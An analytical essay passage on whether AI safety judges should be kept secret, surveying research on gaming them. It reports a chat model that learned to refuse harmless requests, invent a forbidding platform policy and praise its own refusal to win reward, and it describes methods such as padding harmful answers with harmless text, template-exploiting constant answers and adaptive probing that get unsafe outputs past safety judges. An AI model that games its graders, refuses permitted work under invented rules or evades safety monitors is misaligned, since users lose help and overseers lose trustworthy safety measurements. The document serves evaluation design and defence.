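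The obvious reply is that the filter worked. It cut unsafe answers from 5% to 1%, and if an evaluator cared only about reducing harm, it might want every developer to install one. The trouble is what happens to comparisons between products. Suppose a rival builds its own filter, which catches 90% of unsafe answers, and the judge misses 20% of the remainder. Leaving false alarms aside, the results per 10,000 answers are:

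| System | Unsafe answers that reach users | Unsafe answers the judge flags | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 | 400 | 4% |
| Copy of the judge as a filter | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Rival's own filter | 50 | 40 | 0.4% |

The rival's product is twice as safe and gets the worse score. A buyer who trusted the benchmark would pick the wrong one.

False alarms make this worse. They can keep even a flawless model from getting the top grade, but a model that includes a copy of the judge can use it to screen its answers and never submit one that would trigger a false alarm.

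The filter may also raise the benchmark score more than it protects real users. Ghosh and colleagues note that a judge built only for a benchmark has an easy task, because its makers know all the prompts in advance, and that this makes it much less useful elsewhere. A copied judge that catches 80% of unsafe answers to benchmark prompts could catch far fewer in ordinary use.

To use this trick, a developer needs a working copy of the judge or something very close to one. Publishing the rubric or the error rates doesn't provide that, so the filter problem is an argument for hiding only the weights, working prompts and combining rule.

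### How hard a developer can push

A filter leaves the model unchanged. A developer can also have the model write many answers to each prompt and keep the one the judge rates highest (best-of-n sampling), or use the judge's verdicts as a reward in training. Most of the evidence on the effects of these methods comes from reward models, which are similar to judges. Developers train them to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

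Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then optimised a language model against each imitation and checked the results with the original. The imitation's score kept climbing, while the true score rose for a while and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the true gain followed

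R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, and the developer would have done better to leave the model alone. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict their results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the true score.

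Choosing answers by a judge's score almost unavoidably exaggerates how good they are. Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus some random error. The highest scores will then partly reflect quality and partly reflect errors that happened to be favourable. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, only half of the apparent improvement is real. The true quality still rises, though, and with well-behaved errors it never falls. Gao and colleagues did see it fall, so either the errors had an unusual distribution or the optimisation was finding answers that the reward model consistently misjudged. The argument for secrecy depends only on the exaggeration, which can mislead a buyer even when the improvement is real.

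An evaluator might hope to solve this by buying more human labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, suggest that this would be slow going. They find that the true gain available from optimising against a learned reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the amount of optimisation, measured as d² in the earlier formula. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and may do harm. Taken at face value, doubling the best attainable gain would mean going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. In their experiments, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root of the logarithm fitted the peak scores very well. For the smallest model a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but that is hardly better news for the evaluator.

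Judges built on language models have the same weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the true judge and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its scores, then used those judges to train three chat models. When the small judges gave a score straight away, most of the chat models eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained them. The true judge's scores for the same models rose and then dropped, and using larger judges only delayed the drop.

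One of these judges had 14 billion parameters and a rubric that the true judge wrote for each question. On ordinary answers, its agreement with the true judge was about 0.90, where 1 is perfect, but chat models still gamed it. An evaluator therefore can't infer from good validation results that its judge would resist gaming once published. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) explains that an optimiser moves towards cases where the judge and human raters disagree, because those are where it can most easily raise its score. In its experiment, without any hint, the optimiser found that a judge was sensitive to certain keywords. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) likewise distinguishes a judge that can evaluate outputs from one that can reliably guide their improvement.

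When judges reasoned before giving a score, one chat model learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add a note approving of its own refusal. Asked for 350 words on the habits of successful people, it replied that the platform's policy did not allow it to write text. Liu and colleagues found this trick in all of the roughly 100 answers they inspected. Until they read the answers, the reasoning judges had seemed to do much better, because the true judge's scores kept going up. Rewriting the true judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help.

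None of these experiments used a safety judge. A safety judge would be right to pass a pointless refusal, so this trick would make a model useless without making it dangerous. Self-praise could also follow an unsafe answer, but it is much less clear how quickly a safety judge's false-safe rate would rise under this kind of pressure.

### Whether optimising makes the model safer

The best objection to secrecy is that the first part of Gao and colleagues' curve goes up. Training against a decent judge improves a model for a while, and a developer that checks the results with its own human raters can stop near the peak. For that developer, a public judge would be a free safety tool.

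Early models of gaming in economics and computer science mostly assumed that people could only fake their qualifications, according to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026). Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) then let people genuinely improve. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), each person compares how much effort manipulation and improvement take and how likely each is to succeed. Moving the pass mark changes who manipulates and who improves, but the kind of outcome depends on the effort each option takes and its chance of success.

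A developer's incentive to game a public judge probably grows as its model gets safer. The judge discussed earlier has a 20% false-safe rate and a 4% false-unsafe rate. When 5% of a model's answers are unsafe, slightly more than half of the answers it flags are unsafe, so the developer has plenty to gain from fixing them. When only 0.5% are unsafe, the judge flags about 4.4% of answers, and nine-tenths of those are false alarms. The developer can then improve its score far more by learning which harmless phrasings get flagged than by removing the last unsafe answers. Publishing the judge is therefore most likely to encourage gaming among the good models that compete for the top grades.

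### Publishing a judge that expects gaming

Even if developers do game a public judge, its owner could allow for that in advance. This is the idea behind strategic classification, which Hardt and colleagues describe as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and changes its features whenever the benefit of being accepted outweighs the burden of changing them. The Jury wins by classifying people correctly by their original features.

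*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with scores from 1 to 100, where people with 50 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and each extra point costs a third. If the Jury sets the pass mark at 50, people with 48 or 49 will pay to reach it. If it sets the mark at 52, someone with 49 would have to pay the full value of acceptance, so they don't, while people with 50 or 51 pay for the points they need. This public rule gives everyone the correct result, but some qualified people have to spend money to be accepted.

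Hardt and colleagues show that the Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when the costs have a fairly simple structure. With arbitrary costs, finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. They call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can learn about a rule from its results, but they accept that it may sometimes be necessary.

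This is a good answer to the argument for secrecy when gaming takes a lot of effort, but changing text takes very little. A fixed public rule can't distinguish two kinds of answer if a developer can effortlessly turn one into the other. For example, AILuminate passes medical advice if it contains a disclaimer, which a developer can easily add. A public judge would be much harder to game if its verdicts depended on things that a developer can't change without making the answer safer, such as whether the instructions for a weapon would work.

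### Randomness and hidden weights

Randomness can help where a fixed rule fails. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, half the population is qualified. Being accepted adds 1 to a person's utility, and an unqualified person loses 0.5 by posing as qualified. Any fixed rule is right only half the time, because if it accepts the qualified, everyone else poses as qualified. Suppose instead that the Jury accepts everyone who looks qualified and tosses a coin for each of the others. Posing now raises an unqualified person's chance of acceptance from 0.5 to 1, and this gain only offsets the loss, so nobody poses. The Jury is right about all the qualified people and half of the others, or 75% overall.

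The scheme works only if the Jury can commit to keeping the coin toss. Once everyone has stopped posing, the Jury can see who is qualified and would do better without the toss, but if people expect it to drop the toss, they will start posing again. The scheme also helps less when posing is easier. If posing lowers a person's payoff by 0.05, the Jury has to accept 95% of the people who look unqualified to deter posing, and its accuracy falls to 52.5%. A safety judge that had to pass 95% of the answers it thought unsafe would be of little use.

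Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that if candidates for the civil service didn't know which part of the syllabus an examination would cover, they would have to study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) model this idea in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. An agent divides its effort between two tasks, and the employer wants both done. Agents differ in which task they find easier, and only the agent knows its own type. If the employer publishes fixed weights in a linear pay formula, it can't get both types to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. If it instead announces that a coin toss will decide which task pays more, an agent that dislikes risk will hedge by working on both.

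The employer has to pay a risk-averse agent more to accept the uncertainty of an opaque scheme. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent scheme is better if the agent has no private information about which task is easier, if it isn't risk-averse enough to split its effort between the tasks, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. Opacity works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when it is very risk-averse and the employer can measure performance accurately.

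Some of this fits AI developers well. A developer knows better than the evaluator which hazards its model already handles, and the evaluator wants every hazard covered. Developers probably differ in their attitudes to risk. A company with one important launch and one official test has reason to be cautious, while a company that tests many models and advertises the best result may welcome risk.

Truong and colleagues cite both results to support keeping benchmark content private. The results are better support for hiding test prompts than for hiding the judge. In both models, the contestant knows everything except the outcome of the draw, but a judge that stays secret for years is not drawn from an announced list. Hedging is also valuable in Ederer and colleagues' model only because both tasks are worth doing, whereas a developer that hedges between two judges may just learn to fool both.

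### When secrecy makes the grader worse off

Secrecy can also make the grader less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a Jury that designs its rule to withstand gaming and then keeps it secret. Contestants try to work out the rule from decisions about other people. The "price of opacity" is the Jury's error rate when contestants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it.

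Secrecy creates more errors than it removes whenever the people whose result depends on knowing the rule outnumber the public rule's errors by more than two to one. Suppose the public rule is wrong about 5% of applicants, and 12% of applicants would pass if they knew the rule but fail if they had to guess. The public rule wrongly passes at most 5% of all applicants, so at least 7% deserve to pass but would fail under secrecy. Secrecy therefore creates errors for at least 7% of applicants and removes them for at most 5%.

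This happens because designers who expect gaming set a higher threshold and rely on qualified people to adjust to meet it. If those people can't see the rule, some change too little and others change the wrong thing. Ghalme and colleagues simulated this with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the qualified ones it would have approved if they had known the rule.

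The price of opacity compares open and secret versions of the same rule, and it can also be negative, meaning that secrecy helps. A secret rule that makes no allowance for gaming may beat the best public one. But the result does show that the people secrecy harms are mainly those who deserve to pass and need to know how.

AILuminate's judge ensemble is strict and wrongly flags some harmless answers. If developers of safe models could see which ones, they could reword them, and their scores would become more accurate. The public rubric and practice tests already give them part of what they need. But developers with access to the judge itself could also find the unsafe answers it wrongly passes.

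## Whether a judge can be fooled by someone who has never seen it

Secrecy protects a judge only against attacks that need knowledge of it. Someone who wants unsafe outputs to pass might know the judge's weights, its working prompt, only the name of its base model, or nothing except that an AI model will read the outputs. If tricks that need no knowledge of the judge already work well, hiding it makes it harder to check and adds little protection.

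An attacker who has never seen the judge can try something that fools AI judges in general, or craft an output that fools a public judge and hope the hidden one makes the same mistake. Researchers call it transfer when an output crafted to fool one judge also fools another.

Many experiments on these attacks used judges that graded quality or correctness, so their results apply only partly to safety judges. A quality judge has failed if it gives an empty answer top marks, but a safety judge is right to pass an empty answer because it contains nothing harmful.

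### Harmful answers in a different style

The most direct evidence on safety judges comes from *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025). *Know Thy Judge* tested four judges with public weights: HarmBench's classifier, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. It used 100 answers with human labels, 50 of them unsafe. Each unsafe answer that a judge wrongly marks as safe therefore adds 0.02 to its false-safe rate, so small differences in that rate mean little.

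The researchers first had another AI model retell every answer as a bulleted list, a news report or a story, with the same information. A person who relabelled the retold answers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. In a separate test, the researchers left the answers unchanged and added harmless text after each answer or both before and after it. They used the same edits on all four judges, and none of the edits drew on a judge's weights, prompt or training data.

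| False-safe rate | Original answers | Retold as stories | Harmless text after | Harmless text on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, but it judged every harmful answer safe when harmless text was added before and after it. The same edit had no effect on HarmBench's classifier, but that classifier's false-safe rate rose to 0.94 when Eiras and colleagues lengthened the added passage to at least 8,000 characters.

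The edits could also backfire. Adding harmless text after the answer made ShieldGemma catch more of the unsafe answers, and an attacker who could not see the verdicts would not know this.

An answer's style can distort grades even when nobody is attacking the judge, and keeping the judge secret doesn't prevent this. HarmBench's classifier missed 14% of unsafe answers written as lists and 36% of those written as stories. If two models each answered 10% of prompts unsafely, one in lists and the other in stories, the classifier would report rates of 8.6% and 6.4%, leaving false alarms aside.

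Eiras and colleagues also tried adding a note telling the judge that the answer was safe. The note had almost no effect on the four safety judges. But it raised the false-safe rate of Atla's Selene Mini, a small general-purpose judge, from 0.06 to 0.90. Its false-unsafe rate also rose to 0.90, so it misjudged most safe and unsafe answers. This may explain why results from general-purpose judges often look worse. Al Masoud and colleagues' survey describes an experiment in which a plain instruction to the judge worked better than a more elaborate attack on all five models.

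Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a larger test, also on safety. They took 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals and added a short handwritten passage before or after each one, leaving the answer itself unchanged. They used nine passages and eight judges, and did not tune any passage to any judge. For most of the judges, they also measured how often the same input got a different verdict from the same judge, to separate real effects from noise.

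The passages had little effect on most of the judges, but two were clearly vulnerable. A token refusal in front of a harmful answer raised GPT-4o-mini's false-safe rate from 3% to about 22%. A preface that presented the answer as university course material raised Llama Guard 4's from about 8% to 19%. The course preface had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini, and the token refusal affected Llama Guard 4 less than the course preface did. None of the nine passages affected OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard by more than its own noise. Some passages again backfired. When a disclaimer was placed before the answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten harmful ones that it had previously missed, and still caught all those it had caught before.

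Asking the judge several times doesn't help much. When the researchers ran GPT-4o-mini three times on each answer and took the majority verdict, the token refusal still overturned 18.2% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts, compared with 19.9% on a single run. Llama Guard 4 made the same mistakes nearly every time.

A shorter rubric did reduce the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and look only for harmful content that someone could act on, and the token refusal then overturned only 1.7% of its correct verdicts. The longer rubric had already warned about answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, so the warning alone was not enough. An attacker who knew that the judge was GPT-4o-mini, but had not seen the rubric, could not have known whether the trick would work one time in five or one time in sixty. This is a good reason to keep the judge's prompt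 secret, but switching to the shorter rubric helps the evaluator far more than hiding the longer one would.

These results call for some caution. The harmful answers came from models that are now several generations old, and the general-purpose judges were small or mid-sized. Two people checked a sample of 100 changed verdicts and confirmed that 90 were errors by the judge. The other ten came from wrong labels in the source data.

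### Practising on a stand-in

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, showed early on that attacks can transfer from one model to another. Their judges scored the quality of news summaries and conversational replies. The hypothetical attacker could not query the target judges or see their weights, but had a small open model, FlanT5-xl, to practise on, along with a few dozen sample texts and scoring prompts in the same published style as the targets'.

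The researchers looked for a short phrase that would raise the stand-in's score when added to the end of any text. Adding four words raised its average score from 3.7 to 4.7 out of 5 for summaries and from 2.9 to 4.6 for conversational replies. They then tried the phrases on Llama 2, Mistral and the much larger GPT-3.5.

The phrases worked on nearly all the judges scoring how well a reply continued the conversation. When the judges scored overall quality, the phrases had less effect on the more powerful models, and they worked inconsistently on summaries. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to the shorter phrases than to the longer ones, perhaps because the longer ones had begun to fit quirks of the stand-in. Al Masoud and colleagues write that such phrases can "reliably inflate scores on large target judges", a stronger claim than these findings support.

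Raina and colleagues also found that judges were much harder to fool when they compared two texts than when they scored one alone. In comparisons, the most effective phrase raised the stand-in's estimated probability that a text was the better one only from 50% to 57%. Safety judges normally assess one output at a time, which makes them easier to fool.

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026), a later study of quality judges, also found signs of overfitting. Attacks tuned to one judge seldom worked on others, although all the judges tested favoured longer answers and italics.

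Transfer seems to be a more serious threat when the stand-in is related to the hidden judge. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) studies judges that assess images. The attacker, who had only open models, altered images so that these models would score them too highly. Images altered using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fooled GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights are secret. Altered images also fooled two dedicated safety evaluators, each built from the model family the attacker had practised on.

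This matters for AILuminate's ensemble because a developer could practise on the public models that MLCommons considered as starting points, which include models related to three of the four judges that Eiras and colleagues tested. MLCommons' fine-tuning may have removed some of these models' weaknesses or added new ones, and a developer can't tell which without testing the ensemble itself. Images also give an attacker more freedom than text, since many tiny changes to the pixels are invisible to people.

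### The constant answer that won 86.5%

The strongest apparent evidence that secrecy is useless comes from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The study tested AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of quality, not safety, in which GPT-4 decides whether the tested model or a reference model gave the better answer to each of 805 instructions. The researchers submitted a "null model", a program that returned the same text for every instruction. It won 86.5% of the comparisons after AlpacaEval's adjustment for answer length, while the best verified real model at the time won 57.5%. The same approach scored 83.0 out of 100 on a second quality benchmark, about level with the best model there, and 9.55 out of 10 on a third.

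The researchers assumed that the test instructions were private and tuned the text on a different, public set, so the attacker had never seen the questions. But the attacker knew which model the judge was and had the official template, the fixed text into which the benchmark inserts the instruction and the two answers. The attacker could also query the judge while refining the text, and lacked only the judge's weights.

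Most of the gain came from exploiting the template. Zheng and colleagues first tried constant texts that praised themselves or asked for a high mark, and the ones they submitted won less than 1% of comparisons. A text built around the template's layout, which confused the judge about where the answers began and ended, won 76.8%. Further tuning with queries added another ten points.

Hiding the exact wording of the template would not have been enough to protect the judge. With the open model Llama 3 8B as the judge, the researchers tuned their text on four reworded templates, then tested it on the official one, which the attacker was assumed not to have seen. The text still had a win rate of 92.1%, compared with 95.4% when the attacker had the official template. However, the reworded templates kept the same layout and headings, and the attacker tuned against the same model that later judged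 the text. An evaluator that published a paraphrase of its working prompt would run the same risk.

Changing the judge had a much larger effect. The text that had a win rate of 86.5% with GPT-4 as judge had a win rate of 0.4% with GPT-3.5. Without the final tuning, the text's win rate with GPT-3.5 was 13.5%. So the tuning that helped against GPT-4 made the text transfer worse to GPT-3.5, much as longer phrases did in the experiment by Raina and colleagues. On four open judges, the untuned text won less than 3%. When the attacker could query those judges and tune the text to each, it won more than 95%.

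The study therefore supports keeping a judge's identity and prompt layout secret, and it gives even stronger support for restricting query access. It weakens the case for hiding the test questions, because doing so did very little to stop the attack.

The null model would be pointless in a safety test, since a constant refusal already scores well. The danger would be attaching this kind of text to a harmful answer. Zheng and colleagues showed that adding their text to real answers could still raise the score, but they did not try it with harmful answers or a safety rubric.

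### Failures that open and proprietary judges share

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found their attack by accident. They were training a model to answer questions, and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each answer was correct by looking at the question and a reference answer. Partway through training, the model stopped answering and produced only a stock opening phrase, as if about to begin a solution. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct.

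The researchers then submitted ten answers with no content, such as stock openings in several languages and single punctuation marks, to other judges. They used five sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. They did not adapt the answers to each judge. On average, these are the shares that each judge accepted as correct:

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
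| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The correct number of acceptances was zero for every judge. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their models secret, but this did not prevent the failure. The proprietary judges did better on average than the large open ones, though a small open model did about as well as GPT-4o. Larger models were not always better either, as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did much worse than the 7-billion-parameter one.

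An attacker could also find phrases beyond the original ten. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of sentences for ones close in meaning to the phrases they already had, and most of the new phrases they tried also fooled GPT-4o.

The prompt mattered here too. When the researchers removed the question and showed the judge only the reference answer and the response, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers to school arithmetic problems fell from 88% to zero. Having the judge reason before voting over five attempts did not reliably help, and it made the large Qwen model worse on arithmetic.

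Retraining largely fixed the fault. The researchers took 20,000 opening sentences from model answers, labelled them incorrect, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted the ten empty answers 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them was in its training data. It still agreed closely with human graders on normal answers.

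*One Token* found that judges from different companies can fail on the same input, and that finding carries over to safety judges even though this trick doesn't directly threaten them. The judges in *One Token* were given a reference answer, which should have made grading easier, and a safety judge usually doesn't have one.

Tests of judges that grade quality provide similar evidence. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared many attacks on four judges that graded tasks such as summarising text and writing code. One simple combined attack was the most successful against all four, working about 95% of the time. How easily a judge was fooled also depended heavily on the task, so a good record on one kind of material may be a poor guide to how a judge will do on another.

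### What hiding the judge is worth

These results give a rough estimate of how much attackers gain by knowing which judge they face. An attacker who knew the judge could pick whichever edit worked best against it, among those Eiras and colleagues tried on all four safety judges, and get an average of about 64% of unsafe answers through. An attacker who knew nothing about the judge and always put harmless text on both sides of the answer would get about 58% through. Without edits, 17% get through.

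The same calculation gives smaller numbers but a similar result for the passages that Zhou and colleagues put around harmful answers. Excluding a crude keyword-matching judge, the best passage for each judge overturned an average of 5.8% of correct "unsafe" verdicts, while the token refusal, used on every judge, overturned 5.0%. In both experiments, knowing the judge's identity helped the attacker very little, because one edit was close to the best choice against most of the vulnerable judges.

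With the null model, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the same knowledge. The text that beat GPT-4 won 86.5% of comparisons when the attacker had tuned it to the right judge and 0.4% otherwise.

Whether an attack works on an unseen judge depends on how the attacker made it. An attacker can write a fixed edit by hand, test it on a few public judges and then use it on any other judge. Such an edit exploits weaknesses that many judges share, such as a tendency to react to how an answer sounds or to miss harmful content in a long harmless passage. Secrecy doesn't protect against these weaknesses, because an attacker can find them without access to the hidden judge. An evaluator that relies on secrecy may learn about them after everyone else.

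The evaluator can better address these shared weaknesses by choosing a sturdier judge, improving the rubric, retraining, or combining judges that fail in different ways. If the four judges in *Know Thy Judge* voted together and a single "unsafe" vote failed an answer, at most 12% of the answers with harmless text on both sides could pass, even if the attacker knew all four judges and the voting rule. This is because HarmBench's classifier alone caught 88% of them. But the false-unsafe rate on ordinary answers would be at least 22%, because that classifier flags many safe ones. A much longer harmless passage might also defeat it.

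Secrecy is more useful against weaknesses specific to one judge, such as errors caused by a particular template's layout, or susceptibility to a phrase that a search has optimized against that model. An attacker can't easily find these weaknesses by studying other judges. Guessing is also risky, because an edit that helps with one judge can make another stricter.

How far this applies to safety is less certain than it looks from the numbers. The text experiments on safety judges used fixed edits, and only those on quality judges tuned an attack to one judge and tried it on another. Safety judges might share more weaknesses with each other than quality judges do, because several of the public ones were trained on similar collections of harmful prompts. If so, tuned attacks would transfer better between them, and keeping a judge secret would protect it less.

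Even when a weakness is unique to one judge, secrecy offers less protection if the judge is a modified copy of a public model or if attackers can submit outputs and see the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues had that second kind of access to an open judge, and they raised an attack's success rate from under 3% to over 95% without looking at the weights.

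## What a secret judge reveals through its scores

Developers who can see a judge's verdicts can learn how it behaves, even if its weights and rubric are secret. A developer can submit two versions of an answer, see which one passes, and use the result to decide what to try next. Statisticians call this adaptive use, and it lets a patient developer learn much more than one who has to choose every submission in advance.

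### How much each kind of result gives away

A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A result with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, which gives these upper limits for one test of 12,000 outputs:

| What the developer sees | Most it can learn |
|---|---|
| A score from 1 to 9 for each output | 38,000 bits |
| "Safe" or "unsafe" for each output | 12,000 bits |
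| The exact number of unsafe outputs | 14 bits |
| One of five grades | 2.3 bits |
| Nothing | 0 bits |

The real amounts are lower because many results are predictable. If a judge flags 5% of outputs, 12,000 verdicts carry at most about 3,400 bits.

Scores also show a developer when edits are bringing an unsafe output closer to a safe verdict, a benefit these numbers don't capture. An edit that moves the output from "certainly unsafe" to "probably unsafe" changes the score but not the verdict, so a developer who sees only verdicts can't detect the progress.

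Developers can also use verdicts on individual outputs to train an imitation of the judge. AILuminate's online practice test provides 12,000 verdicts from its private judge per run. After 14 runs, a developer would have about as many verdicts as the 164,000 scores that were enough to train a close imitation of gpt-oss-120b, although a verdict is less informative than a score. The developer could then use its imitation of the private judge as a filter.

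### Learning a judge's tastes in 25 tries

Yang and colleagues measured how quickly an attacker can learn from scores alone. Their attack, BITE, starts with a competent answer and a list of eight kinds of stylistic edit, such as making the answer longer or more cheerful. In each round it picks an edit, another AI model rewrites the answer, and the judge scores the result. BITE then updates its estimate of how much that edit helps with similar answers. It tends to pick edits with high estimates, but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried. It keeps the three best versions for further editing and stops after 25 rounds.

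The researchers tested BITE on five judges, using two sets of chatbot questions and a test of automated paper review. BITE raised the score in more than 65% of cases, and they report a typical gain of 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale.

| Judge | Average gain on chatbot answers | Paper-review score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 2.01 | 6.01 to 6.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.91 | 5.67 to 7.63 |
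| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.73 | 5.28 to 7.44 |
| o3-mini | 1.36 | 7.43 to 7.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.35 | 7.90 to 8.38 |

The chatbot averages seem to include head-to-head comparisons, which use a narrower scale. When the judge scored one answer at a time, as safety judges do, the average gains were between 1.9 and 3.8 points. The gains were larger for factual questions, where style should matter less, than for matters of opinion.

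Some of this gain is probably luck, because the reported score is the best from 25 rounds and the judge may have scored that round too high by chance. Some edits also went beyond style. One added an invented citation, and another claimed that earlier evaluators had loved the answer.

BITE's learning rule added little. Another version chose edits at random but still used the scores to keep the best answers. In direct comparisons, its final answers were only about 0.1 points behind BITE's on average. So a developer can exploit a judge's scores without a clever algorithm, by trying a few known tricks and keeping what works.

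BITE's answers seldom transferred to other judges, but some judges were better to practise on than others. Answers tuned to Qwen3 fooled other judges relatively often, though Qwen3 was hard to fool with answers tuned to other judges. Yang and colleagues suggest that other developers may have trained their models on Qwen's outputs, and that those models picked up its preferences. If so, practising on a widely copied model is a better strategy than practising on an obscure one.

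They also tested some defences. Switching at random between three wordings of the judge's prompt cut the average gain from 3.1 points to 1.8. Having another model strip the style out of every answer worked better, and on one set of questions it lowered BITE's average score from 8.5 to 5.5. But it also lowered the score of the unaltered answers from 6.1 to 5.5, and it requires an extra model call for every answer.

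These experiments didn't test safety. It is somewhat reasonable for a quality judge to prefer a well-presented answer, but a safety judge should give a dangerous answer the same verdict however it is presented. A safety judge that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" would also give BITE much less information, since most edits wouldn't change the verdict. The study is good evidence that a few dozen scores can reveal a judge's weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many unsafe answers would get past a safety judge.

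### A commercial judge with everything hidden

Alibaba's cloud service offers two judges, PAI-Judge and PAI-Judge Plus, through a public interface. It doesn't disclose the underlying model versions, the prompts, the rule for combining scores or any defences. A customer who submits an answer gets marks out of 10 for accuracy, fluency, consistency, relevance and helpfulness, plus an overall mark.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* describes an attempt to fool these judges with RobustJudge, a framework for testing judges against many attacks. The researchers took a flawed answer and tried six standard attacks, which barely changed its marks. They couldn't tell whether Alibaba was filtering the attacks or the judges were resistant. Next they had a small open model rewrite the answer repeatedly, guided by the marks, while keeping the original errors, but this didn't improve the marks consistently.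 Finally they added long stretches of irrelevant text to the rewritten answer, and this combination fooled the judges.

The attack worked erratically, though. As the added text got longer, PAI-Judge's overall mark moved between about 4 and 8. The Plus version gave the same flawed answer about 1 at some lengths and about 8 at another. An attacker who couldn't see the marks might easily have chosen a length that lowered them. The researchers describe this as a case study of a single answer, so it doesn't establish how often the attack would succeed, but it does show that hiding every internal part of a judge may not be enough when the interface returns six numbers for each attempt.

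### How a hidden test wears out

The theory of learning from scores comes from machine-learning contests. On Kaggle, a website that hosts them, teams predict the answers to a set of test items. The site keeps the correct answers secret but shows each team's score on part of the set during the contest. Teams can use these scores to fit their predictions to the hidden answers.

Suppose the score is an average over n hidden answers and someone makes k submissions. If they choose all k in advance, the largest gap between a score and the true accuracy is typically about

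√(log k / n)

which grows very slowly. If they can use earlier scores to choose later submissions, the gap can reach about

√(k / n)

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with yes-or-no questions and a contestant who knows nothing. The contestant submits random guesses, keeps those that scored better than 50%, and makes a final submission by taking a majority vote among them for each question. Each guess they keep agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and voting adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers, the expected results are:

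| Random guesses submitted | Score of the best single guess | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 50% |

Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the false gain from voting but hardly improves the best single guess. The majority vote would be right half the time on new questions.

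Blum and Hardt's remedy is a rule called the Ladder. The organiser chooses a margin, η. When a submission beats the contestant's previous best score by more than η, the organiser announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the organiser just repeats the old best score. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a contestant can see at most about 1/η improvements, however many submissions they make. Most submissions therefore reveal very little. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score is at most about

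(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

and no method can do better than √(log k / n). *Climbing a shaky ladder (2017)* narrows the gap with a randomised version whose error is about 1/n^0.4.

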